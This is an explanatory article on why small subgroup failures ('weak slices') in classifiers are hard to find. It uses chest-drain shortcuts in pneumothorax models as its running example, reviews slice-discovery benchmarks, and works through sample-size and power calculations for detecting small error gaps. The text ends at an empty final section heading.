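# Weak error slices: why small subgroup failures in classifiers are hard to find, and how detection can be improved

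## Subgroup errors and the methods that search for them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as labeling an X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Developers usually judge a classifier by its average performance on a test set, a collection of examples whose correct labels they know. The average can look good even when the classifier does badly on one kind of input. Researchers call such a subgroup of inputs a slice, and since the late 2010s they have built algorithms that search for failing slices automatically. These slices are much harder to find when the classifier makes only slightly more errors on them than on other inputs.

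### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known example comes from medicine. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many archived X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting tubes.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much this mattered in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They took an existing neural network for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. The radiologist found that cases without a drain were very common among the pneumothoraces the network had missed, then labelled the test set for drains so that the team could score cases with and without them separately. They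 used the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with drains and 0.77 on cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated, rather than on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a correct reading.

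Other groups found the same pattern in other data. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models on the public CheXpert collection and got an AUC of 0.85 when every pneumothorax case in the test had a drain and 0.77 when none did. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested one algorithm on 3,062 X-rays from a single hospital and measured an AUC of 0.767 with drains and 0.601 without. For a later version, they added training images from more clinics and had people outline the collapsed region in every positive case. The AUCs rose to 0.892 and 0.831, and the gap narrowed from about 0.17 to 0.06. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models of a newer kind, trained to match images with text, and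 five of them still did better on images with drains.

The size of the difference depends on the data and on the comparison. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. Their standard model reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images that fitted this pattern and 0.23 on images that broke it, which is far worse than guessing. In the second group, it usually ranked patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain.

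At the other extreme, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found that the scores of a classifier built on the medical model MedCLIP differed only slightly, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The difference may be small partly because both the sick and the healthy patients in their drain group had drains, so the drains could not help to tell them apart. In the test by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the healthy patients had no drains. Some of the labels in the MedCLIP study were also wrong. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, and three of them showed a drain despite being labelled as having none.

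### How an average hides a slice

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 with drains and 200 without. The model misses 40 of the cases with drains (5%) and 60 of those without (30%), so it detects 900 of the 1,000, or 90%. Someone who sees only the overall rate cannot tell this model from one that misses 10% of each group.

A slice, then, is a subgroup of the data whose members share an attribute that a person could name, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". The error gap is the model's error rate inside the slice minus its error rate outside it, here 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, put the same idea formally. A model underperforms on a slice when

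E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε

where ℓ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, S = 1 marks the examples inside the slice, and ε is the smallest shortfall that matters for the application. If ℓ is accuracy, the condition just means that the error gap is larger than ε. The group's plain-language summary, Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, compares the slice with the model's overall performance instead. That makes the same failure look smaller, since the overall figure already includes the slice: 30% against 10% is a difference of 20 points, not 25.

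Here, a weak slice is one with a small error gap that would still be there in fresh data of the same kind. (Some papers use the phrase for any slice on which a model does badly.) Suppose the model misses 8% of the cases without drains instead of 30%. It then misses 16 of those 200 patients, six more than it would at a 5% rate. Those six extra misses are mixed in with 50 ordinary ones, and the model catches 94.4% of cases overall. Another 200 patients without drains might easily have produced six more misses or six fewer by chance.

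Even a very large accuracy gap may have little effect on the average if the slice is small. In the online walkthrough *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties in celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. The model was right 99.1% of the time on people without neckties, but its reported accuracy was 51.9% on people without neckties who wore glasses. Both figures can be correct only if glasses-wearers made up less than about 2% of the people without neckties.

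### Known subgroups and unknown ones

Once someone has thought of drains, it is fairly straightforward to label the test images for them and compare the error rates with and without them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general approach schema completion, in which an expert lists the subgroups that matter and labels them all. They applied it to a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of those in one less common location and 90.0% of those that a radiologist had marked as subtle. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and notes that it depends on metadata, the recorded facts about each example that let a tester select the subset.

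Often there is no such record. Many chest X-ray collections, for example, do not record which patients had drains. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, report that clinical logs also omit differences in the image signal itself, which can degrade a model's performance. An expert's list is also limited to what the expert thought of.

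The obvious alternative is to read through the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but this depends heavily on the reader. The Domino walkthrough displays all 155 images that a car detector got wrong so that visitors can look for trends, which is slow and difficult even with that many images. Weak slices are harder still to find this way. In the invented hospital example, when the gap is 25 points, 60 of the 100 missed cases lack a drain, and a careful reader would probably notice. When the gap is 3 points, 16 of the 56 missed cases (29%) lack a drain, compared with 20% of all cases, and few people would spot that difference by looking through images.

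Slice discovery uses an algorithm to do this search. A slice discovery method takes a trained model and a labelled dataset, with no information about subgroups, and returns candidate slices, which are sets of examples that may share a cause of failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the drain data, running a standard clustering algorithm on the pneumothorax cases and comparing a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of finding the cause. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the images showing metal hardware, which the model handled unusually well. They made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

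### From a pile of errors to a candidate slice

Most current methods follow a common outline, which Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, set out for medical images.

The method first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. The embedding can come from the last internal layer of the classifier under test or from a separate model such as CLIP, which places images and text in one shared space. Many methods then compress the embedding, for example from thousands of numbers to 128 or even two.

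The next step is to group the examples, usually with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds and estimates which cloud each example belongs to. Methods differ in when they use the classifier's errors. Olesen and colleagues cluster images with the disease and images without it separately, and look at the classifier's performance only afterwards. Domino uses the true labels and the predictions while it forms the groups. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) discards every correctly classified example and clusters only the mistakes.

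A method may produce dozens of groups, so it has to rank them. Olesen and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). They recompute it on random resamples of each cluster and pick the cluster that still scores badly in its most favourable resamples, which guards against choosing a small cluster that looks bad by chance. Konforti and colleagues cannot rank by error rate because their groups contain only errors. They rank a group higher if its members receive the same wrong label and lie close together, and lower if it is very small.

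The last step is to work out what the members of a group have in common. In many methods, a person does this by looking at the images. Domino can also search a large set of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the group. For the car detector, the phrases it found pointed to photographs taken from inside a car.

The approach can reveal patterns that people had missed. Earlier researchers had seen that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women but could not explain why. In the study by Olesen and colleagues, the worst and best groups differed in how many patients had drains, which were not equally common in men and women. When the team balanced the test set for drains, the performance difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. For atelectasis, another lung condition, the team used the groups to find a cue that nobody had reported, heart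 monitor cables. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst group and 10% of those from the best group.

### Judging the result

Eyuboglu and colleagues require a discovered slice to have a high error rate and to be coherent, meaning that its members align with a concept a person can understand. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A group made of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but probably no theme, while "photographs taken outdoors" is a coherent group that the model may classify well. Meeting both is harder, and the Domino walkthrough includes one discovered group whose images seem to have nothing in common. For a weak slice the two requirements also conflict, because the model classifies most members of the true slice correctly, as it did for 92% of the patients without drains in the hospital example.

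To test a method, researchers usually plant a slice, which means altering the training data so that the model fails on a subgroup they choose. They then know which slice the method should find. The method ranks the members of a candidate slice by how strongly they belong to it, and the usual score, precision-at-10, is the fraction of the top ten that are in the true slice. In the necktie example, all ten showed a person with glasses and no necktie, so the score was 1.0. If three had shown people without glasses, it would have been 0.7.

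*GH-ESD* (2025) gives a reason not to also measure how much of the true slice a method recovered. People can describe the same failure broadly or narrowly, so one true slice may correspond to several candidates, or several true slices to one candidate, and the share recovered then depends on how the evaluator matches them.

Chance can inflate precision-at-10, because Eyuboglu and colleagues compare every candidate with the true slice and keep the best score. If the slice makes up 5% of the data and a method returns ten candidates chosen at random, the best of them will still score 0.2 or more about 59% of the time. A low score is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the slice, while a score near 1 is unlikely to occur by chance.

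Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 trained models with known slices, and it identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In an appendix, they add that discovery is "particularly difficult when the strength of the slice (α) is low", where α is the setting they used to cause each failure. They offered no remedy and listed the problem among their directions for future work. This leaves open why these methods miss small failures, and whether a better method, or simply more data, would find them.

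## What slice strength measures

Eyuboglu and colleagues chose the strength α of each slice before they trained a model, whereas a tester can measure the error gap only afterwards. Slice strength is not a reliable stand-in for that gap. A higher α probably widens the gap in many of their experiments and probably narrows it in others, and it has no influence on the gap in the experiments that use simulated models.

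Other sources use α for different things, none of which measures how badly a model fails. In *AutoSlicer* (2022), α is the threshold for statistical significance. A slice counts as a finding only if its p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) is below α. A slice-finding script published by Apache, the open-source software group, uses α to weight error against slice size, so that it looks only for large slices when α is 0 and only for high error when α is 1. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), α is the share of the data that a candidate slice may cover.

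### Three ways to plant a failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues start from datasets that already have detailed labels. ImageNet arranges its 1.2 million images in a hierarchy, with narrow classes inside broad ones, and CelebA records 40 attributes for each of its celebrity photographs. The researchers choose what a classifier should recognise and a subgroup on which they want it to fail, then remove or relabel some of the data to cause that failure. They build three kinds of slice, one for each of three common causes they chose after surveying published failures.

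A rare slice is a subclass with most of its images removed, so that it makes up only a proportion α of its class, between 0.01 and 0.1. In one problem in dcbench, the public release of the benchmark, the classifier has to recognise food and the rare subclass is hay, which ImageNet's hierarchy places under food. Here α is 0.0171. One of the problem's data files has 9,044 rows, one per image. Even if hay made up 1.71% of all these images, and not just of the food images, there would be only about 155 pictures of it.

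For a correlation slice, images are selected so that the label correlates with another attribute, as collapsed lungs do with drains, and α, between 0.2 and 0.8, is the strength of that correlation. For a noisy-label slice, the labels of one subclass are made wrong with probability α, between 0.01 and 0.3. This imitates errors such as those made when annotators from one country label street signs in another.

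A low α therefore means a mild cause of failure in correlation and noisy-label slices, but few examples in rare slices. A model trained on very few pictures of hay has less chance to learn to recognize it, and its errors on those pictures barely affect the training loss, so lowering α should if anything widen the gap. But the failure is harder to notice because there are so few pictures of hay to examine. Eyuboglu and colleagues give this scarcity as the likely reason why methods generally score lower on rare slices than on the others.

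Label noise has a complication of its own, because it can produce an error gap even when the model handles the slice perfectly well. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers misreads 5% of images everywhere, and 30% of the labels in one subclass are wrong. If the test labels contain the same noise, a tester counts an error whenever the classifier is right and the label wrong, or the other way round:

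0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32

The measured error rate is 32% inside the slice and 5% outside it, a gap of 27 points. At α = 0.01 the same calculation gives a gap of 0.9 points. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, which would put the noise in both. The model may also learn from the wrong labels and make real mistakes on top of these measured errors. Such a slice is worth fixing, but some or all of the fault may lie in the labels.

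Some problems in the public release fall outside the published ranges for α. dcbench lists problems with α = 0.4 in which the target is "vehicle", an ImageNet class. According to Yu and colleagues, all the correlation slices in the release come from CelebA, so these must be rare or noisy-label problems, and 0.4 is above the stated maximum for both.

### Why a stronger correlation makes a smaller slice

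In a correlation slice, α also determines the size of the slice. Let Y = 1 mean that a patient has a collapsed lung and C = 1 that the X-ray shows a drain. The slice consists of the patients for whom Y and C differ, which are those with a collapsed lung but no drain and those with a drain but no collapsed lung. These examples are often called bias-conflicting because they go against the correlation the model may have learned to rely on.

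The correlation between two yes/no variables is

α = [P(Y = 1, C = 1) − P(Y = 1) P(C = 1)] / (σ_Y σ_C)

where σ is the standard deviation. For a yes/no variable that is "yes" a fraction μ of the time, σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Suppose half the patients have a collapsed lung and half have a drain. Then both standard deviations are 1/2, and the formula becomes

α = [P(Y = 1, C = 1) − 1/4] / (1/4), so P(Y = 1, C = 1) = (1 + α)/4

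Half of all patients have a collapsed lung, so those without a drain make up 1/2 − (1 + α)/4 = (1 − α)/4 of the data. Healthy patients with a drain make up the same share, and the whole slice is

(1 − α)/4 + (1 − α)/4 = (1 − α)/2

At α = 0.2, the slice is 40% of the data. At α = 0.8, it is 10%.

The gap tends to grow with α, perhaps because drains become a better predictor of the label. With the same numbers, a classifier that used only the drain would be right for everyone outside the slice, which is 60% of patients at α = 0.2 and 90% at α = 0.8, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore gains little from learning to use drains at the low setting and much more at the high one. So a low-α correlation slice is large and probably has a small gap, while a low-α rare slice is small and probably has a large one. Averaging over "low-strength" slices of both kinds mixes two different problems.

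The gap depends on how easily the model can learn the real signal, as well as on the correlation. Kina and Petersen's model did far worse than guessing on images that broke its training pattern, yet the correlation in its training set was only 0.5, assuming both classes were equally common. That is near the middle of the range that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. If a collapsed lung were as easy to detect as a drain, the same correlation might produce only a small gap.

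The formula (1 − α)/2 also requires both variables to be balanced. Suppose half the patients have a collapsed lung but only 10% have a drain. Even if every patient with a drain has a collapsed lung, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.33, and the slice of patients with a collapsed lung but no drain is still 40% of the data. To reach a correlation of 0.8, a benchmark builder would have to discard images until drains and collapsed lungs were about equally common.

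### A misprint in the recipe

To build a dataset with a chosen correlation, one has to work out how many images to keep of each combination of label and attribute. The appendix to the Domino paper gives the number with both as

n₁₁ = α(n − 1) s_Y s_C + n_Y n_C / n

where n is the total number of images, n_Y and n_C are the numbers with the label and with the attribute, and s_Y and s_C are the standard deviations. The formula is right, but the appendix then gives each standard deviation as μ(1 − μ). That is the variance, and the standard deviation is its square root. The programmer jseabold (2016), who posted code on GitHub for the same general task of generating correlated yes/no variables, takes the root.

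If the benchmark's code followed the printed version, the true correlations would be much weaker than their labels. With balanced variables, the code would use 1/4 instead of 1/2 for each standard deviation, making their product 1/16 instead of 1/4, so a dataset labelled α would have a true correlation of α/4. Labels from 0.2 to 0.8 would correspond to true correlations from 0.05 to 0.2, and the slices would make up between 47.5% and 40% of the data. The shortfall would be larger with unbalanced variables.

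The missing square root may well be only a typing error. A few lines earlier, the same appendix drops a factor of n from the covariance formula, yet the next line is correct. The documentation doesn't show which formula the code uses, because dcbench's *Index* lists functions that download, load and score the problems but none that builds them. Counting images would settle the question. In a balanced problem labelled 0.6, 20% of the images should be bias-conflicting if the code takes the square root, and 42.5% if it does not.

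### How large the gaps are

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a separate network on each dataset and kept a setting only if the network's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it. That left 1,235 settings, of which 706 had correlation slices, 327 noisy-label slices and 202 rare slices.

The rule makes sense for a benchmark, since a method should not be penalized for missing a failure that never happened, but it also excludes the weakest slices. The hospital model that missed 8% of patients without drains and 5% of those with them would not have qualified. In the low-α settings that did qualify, a mild cause had an unusually large effect, so the warning about low strength comes from slices whose gaps were nominally above 10 points. Yu and colleagues set a similar threshold in their case studies. When tuning their method, they accepted a candidate slice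 from an image classifier only if its accuracy was at least 15 points below the overall accuracy.

It is less clear how strictly the 10-point rule was enforced. Yu and colleagues checked the 886 publicly available settings and found that the model was more accurate on some of the slices marked as failures than it was overall. Many settings contain more than one marked slice, and they dealt with this problem by using only the worst slice in each.

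The counts in the Domino paper raise the same doubt. For correlation slices in natural images, the paper lists 520 settings with trained models and 520 with simulated models, and the rule did not apply to the simulated ones. If both lists came from the same 520 designs, the rule removed nothing, even though some of the CelebA problems in dcbench had an α of only 0.2. For correlation slices in chest X-rays, the paper lists 176 trained settings and 352 simulated ones, a difference that looks more like the effect of a rule.

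A trained model may also fail on subgroups that nobody planted, and a method that reports one of those gets no credit. To avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues made a second set of settings that used simulated models instead of trained networks. For each example, they drew a prediction at random from a distribution that depended on the example's true label and on whether it was in the slice. Inside the slice, they set both the sensitivity (the share of positive cases correctly detected) and the specificity (the share of negative cases correctly ruled out) to 0.4. Outside the slice, both were 0.75 for natural images and 0.8 for medical data. Errors outside the slice were random, so they were unlikely to share a theme that a method could find.

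Because sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy inside the slice is 40% whatever the mix of positive and negative cases. The error gap is therefore 35 points for natural images and 40 for medical data at every value of α. If methods do worse on these models at low α, a small gap cannot be the reason. Eyuboglu and colleagues do not say whether the difficulty they noticed at low strength came from the trained models, the simulated ones or both, which weakens their remark as evidence about small error gaps.

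### Strength, coherence and size

Two candidate slices can be equally strong, with the same gap, and still differ in whether a person can tell what they contain. Yu and colleagues measured this with a coherence score that uses no subgroup labels. They link each image to the ten images with the most similar embeddings, then count how many of those ten are also in the slice, on average. They tested the score on a classifier for CheXpert chest X-rays that was right for only 45.5% of ill patients. Domino and their own method returned candidate slices of the same size, and the classifier's accuracy was 31.5% on both. The coherence score was 1.5 for Domino's slice and 4.7 for theirs. The images they sampled from their own slice were all frontal views, while those from Domino's were a mixture.

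Size also determines how much the gap shrinks when a tester compares the slice with the model's overall performance, as AutoSlicer allows and Yu and colleagues do. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, that comparison multiplies the gap by (1 − p). A 10-point gap becomes 9 points for a correlation slice that covers 10% of the data and 6 points for one that covers 40%. The comparison therefore understates the gap most for large slices, which are the ones a weak correlation produces.

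To see how much damage a slice does, one has to combine size and gap. The excess errors of a slice are the errors that would disappear if the model did as well inside it as outside:

excess errors = number of examples in the slice × error gap

Divided by the size of the whole dataset, this is also how much the overall error rate would fall.

Gap and excess errors can behave very differently, as results from Yu and colleagues show. They ran their method on a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA photographs, repeating the search with different limits on slice size. The classifier was right for 76.4% of blond people. The accuracies below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

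| Share of blond people in the slice | Accuracy inside | Error gap (points) | Excess errors per 1,000 blond people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 57.8 | 6 |
| 5% | 33.8% | 44.8 | 22 |
| 10% | 48.9% | 30.6 | 31 |
| 20% | 56.6% | 24.8 | 50 |
| 30% | 67.7% | 12.4 | 37 |

The slice with the widest gap accounts for the fewest excess errors. The slice that accounts for the most has less than half that gap but is twenty times as large. None of these slices is weak, meaning that its gap is only a few points, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller gaps.

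Suppose a group of hospitals uses the model from the earlier example on 100,000 patients with collapsed lungs. Of these, 20,000 have no drain, and the model misses 3 percentage points more of them than of the rest, which comes to 600 extra missed cases. Suppose the model also has a 40-point gap on 500 patients with an unusual implant, which comes to 200 extra missed cases. The weak slice causes three times as many extra misses, although a search that ranks slices by error rate would put the implant slice far ahead. In general, a slice with a 3-point gap causes more extra errors than one with a 40-point gap if it is more than about 13 times as large.

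Ranking by error rate also tends to put slices at the top that are too small to matter or aren't real failures, because performance measured on a small slice is noisy (*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, 2018). The weight in Apache's script lets the user move the ranking towards larger slices, but someone still has to decide how much size should count.

The harm from a weak slice also depends on the risk to each patient and the kind of error, not only on the number of excess errors. A patient with the implant faces an added risk of error of 40 in 100, which should matter to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the model for that patient, however few such patients there are. A correlation slice mixes collapsed lungs without drains, which the model tends to miss, with healthy lungs that have drains, which it tends to flag. A false alarm may lead to a second look at the X-ray, while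 a missed case without a drain is probably a patient whom nobody has treated yet. The case for looking for weak slices is strongest when the slice is large and its errors do serious harm, as with the patients without drains, where a gap of 3 points could leave hundreds of people without treatment.

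## Testing a small error gap in a known subgroup

Suppose the hospital has already labelled its test set for chest drains. It then only has to test whether the model misses a larger share of patients without drains than of patients with them, which requires no search or clustering. Even in this easiest case, a test on 200 patients without drains would probably fail to confirm a 3-point gap.

### Sampling error, false alarms and power

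The 200 patients are a sample of all the patients without drains that the model will be used on. If the model's long-run miss rate for all such patients is 8%, the number of misses in a sample of 200 typically deviates from the expected 16 by √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 3.8 patients, which is 1.9 percentage points. For the 800 patients with drains, whose long-run miss rate is 5%, the typical deviation is 0.8 points. The two deviations are independent, so their squares add, and the measured gap has a typical deviation, or standard error, of √(1.9² + 0.8²), about 2.1 points.

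Chance alone can produce a gap, so testers usually set a threshold that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no true gap. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a gap is statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 4 points. The true gap is 3 points, so the measured gap passes that threshold only about 30% of the time. This probability of detecting the gap is the test's statistical power.

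Low power also inflates the gaps that the test detects. A measured gap must be at least 4 points to be significant here, so whenever the test detects the true 3-point gap, the measured gap is too large by about a third or more.

### How many examples a small gap needs

Testers usually aim for 80% power. The measured gap scatters around the true gap δ, and it clears the threshold 80% of the time if δ is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n examples in each group, an error rate of p outside the slice and q inside it, the squared standard error is [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n. Solving for n gives

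n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

If the model gets 10% of inputs wrong outside the slice and 12% inside it, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.02², or about 3,800. The table shows how n changes with the gap when the error rate outside the slice stays at 10%.

| Error rate in the slice | Gap (points) | Examples needed in each group | Examples needed in the slice if the comparison group is very large |
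|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 59 | 41 |
| 15% | 5 | 680 | 400 |
| 12% | 2 | 3,800 | 2,100 |
| 11% | 1 | 14,700 | 7,700 |

Because δ is squared, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Shrinking the gap from 20 points to 2 multiplies that number by 65 rather than 100, because error rates near zero vary less from sample to sample. A tester who looks only for excess errors, and accepts a 5% false-alarm risk in that direction, can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about a fifth fewer examples. Testing many subgroups requires a stricter threshold, and therefore more data.

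The last column matters because a slice is usually much smaller than the rest of the data. With a large comparison group, p is known almost exactly, so its term drops out of the formula. In these cases, this reduces the number of slice examples needed by less than half, and no amount of extra data from outside the slice can reduce it further. For the hospital's gap of 8% against 5%, equal groups would need about 1,055 patients each. With four times as many patients with drains as without, the hospital would need about 745 without drains and 2,980 with them. Even with unlimited patients with drains, it would need about 640 without drains.

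An experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) fits this calculation well. It used generated data in which a classifier detected 85% of positive cases in a comparison group of 150,000 examples and 70% in small planted subgroups. The test flagged 9% of subgroups with about 5 positive cases, 52% with about 27, 85% with about 72 and 95% with about 108. The formula gives 80% power at 73 positive cases. The percentages are rough because there were only about 60 subgroups of each size, and a 15-point gap is not small.

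*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula that allows groups of different sizes and a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor will accept. The tolerance plays the same role as ε in Eyuboglu and colleagues' definition of an underperforming slice. It is subtracted from δ before squaring, so when gaps are small, the audit needs many more patients. If the hospital would accept a 1-point gap, it has to distinguish a 3-point gap from 1 point instead of from 0, which takes (3/2)², or 2.25, times as many patients.

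The formula can also give the smallest gap a tester could reliably find with the data they have. This is the minimum detectable effect, usually defined as the true gap at which the test has 80% power. For the hospital's 200 and 800 patients, it is about 7 points. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times the data.

### Why sensitivity needs more data

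Sensitivity is measured only on positive cases, so the hospital's numbers above count only patients with collapsed lungs. If one X-ray in twenty shows a collapsed lung, the hospital would need about 74,000 randomly collected X-rays to get the 745 cases without drains and 2,980 with them. Measuring accuracy instead would use every X-ray, but it may not help. If the model's extra errors are all missed collapsed lungs, a 3-point gap in sensitivity becomes a 0.15-point gap in accuracy.

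Singh and colleagues illustrate the sample sizes needed with a model that predicts whether a person in a US census survey earns more than $50,000. The model predicted this for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, and detecting that difference takes about 855 people in total. Its sensitivity was 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. That gap is wider, but detecting it takes 1,379 people, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who earn more than $50,000. Detecting a 3-point gap in specificity takes 6,540 people.

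These totals assume that the auditor chooses how many people to sample from each group. The best split is proportional to the groups' standard deviations, and for positive predictions it is close to half and half. Black people made up only 7% of the survey data, so an auditor who sampled at random would need about 3,400 people instead of 855.

Published comparisons can rest on very few positive cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, compares sensitivity by race for a model that predicts hospital readmission in people with diabetes. The two smallest groups had 43 and 31 readmissions. With so few, the minimum detectable effect is 30 percentage points or more if both sensitivities are between 30% and 70%. These readmissions also came from only 38 and 24 patients, and repeat visits by the same patient add less information than visits by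 new ones.

### Subgroup sizes in a simulated clinical audit

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compared the size of patient subgroups with the size a test would need. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them by 15 attributes, such as race, income and housing, and by three pairs of attributes, which produced 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 held-out patients (patients not used to train the model). Fifty-four subgroups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

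The gap here is the larger of the differences between groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate. They estimate that detecting a true gap of 0.05 (5 percentage points) with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. No subgroup could have come near that size, because each simulated population had only 12,000 patients and most of them were used for training.

Their table of power and minimum detectable effects is inconsistent. For 1,000 patients per group, it lists 15% power at a 5-point gap and a minimum detectable effect of 4.6 points. The second figure should mean that the test has 80% power at a 4.6-point gap, so the two figures cannot describe the same test. The 15% figure is also too low for 1,000 usable cases per group. Even with error rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest, the power would be about 61%.

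The power figures and the minimum detectable effects probably disagree because the power figures are based only on positive cases, perhaps 15% of each group, while the minimum detectable effects are based on everyone. Roy and colleagues point out that only positive cases count towards sensitivity, so the power figures are probably the ones to trust. The last column below gives the minimum detectable effects consistent with the power figures.

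| Patients per group | Power at a 5-point gap (Roy and colleagues) | Minimum detectable effect as printed (points) | Minimum detectable effect implied by the power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 6.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6 | 15 |
| 4,000 | 45% | 2.3 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 73% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 12,000 | 88% | 1.3 | 4.4 |

On this reading, two groups of the median size, 308, could reliably reveal only gaps of about 28 points or more. Even 8,000 patients per group would give slightly less than 80% power, which would take about 9,500 per group.

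Elsewhere in the paper, Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating each attribute's minimum detectable effect from the positive cases in its smallest subgroup. For age, that subgroup had 30 positive cases, and the minimum detectable effect was 33 points. The measured gap was only 11 points, so it was to be expected that it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, whether or not the model treats age groups differently. The measured gap was smaller than the minimum detectable effect for 12 of the 15 attributes.

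That comparison is only a rough guide. Disability had a measured gap of 9.5 points and a minimum detectable effect of 17, yet the gap was significant for all 16 diseases. One reason may be that the significance test pooled three simulated populations, while the counts of positive cases appear to come from one. Another possible reason is that a difference in false positives is measured on the negative cases, which are more numerous.

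### Where the formula breaks down

The bell-curve approximation is poor when a group contains few errors. If a model makes no errors on a small slice, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the tester knew the error rate exactly.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals by simulating results for models whose true accuracy they knew. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the standard bell-curve interval did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 examples, and less often with fewer. Comparisons between two small samples had the same problem. Two alternatives worked well at every size they tried: the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that does not shrink to zero width, and a Bayesian interval, which starts from a neutral assumption about the accuracy and updates it with the data. *How to Run Statistics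 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for small samples of right-or-wrong answers, along with an interval closely related to the Bayesian one.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, found larger discrepancies in a more complicated procedure, which looked for subgroups of intensive-care patients in which two models differed in AUC. In simulated subgroups of 25 patients with no true difference, the procedure reported a difference 60.6% of the time, while the large-sample formula predicted 29.2%. The observed and predicted rates were closer from about 200 patients upwards. These results show how inaccurate a large-sample formula can be in a small subgroup, although the rates don't apply to an ordinary comparison of two groups, for which the formula would predict 5%. His confidence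 intervals for a related index were much closer to target, containing the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and about 95% of the time with 50 or more.

In his real data, 75% of subgroups defined by one attribute had enough patients for adequate power, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three. Narrowly defined slices are therefore the most likely to need small-sample methods.

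In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare how often two groups receive a favourable decision. They use the bell curve only if each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, and otherwise use a Bayesian test. If errors are counted in place of unfavourable decisions, the hospital's 16 misses are too few for the bell curve, and their rule would require the Bayesian test. The samples needed to test a weak slice are usually large enough for the bell curve, so the main danger is that a tester with far fewer examples will trust a significant result anyway.

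### What a non-significant result means

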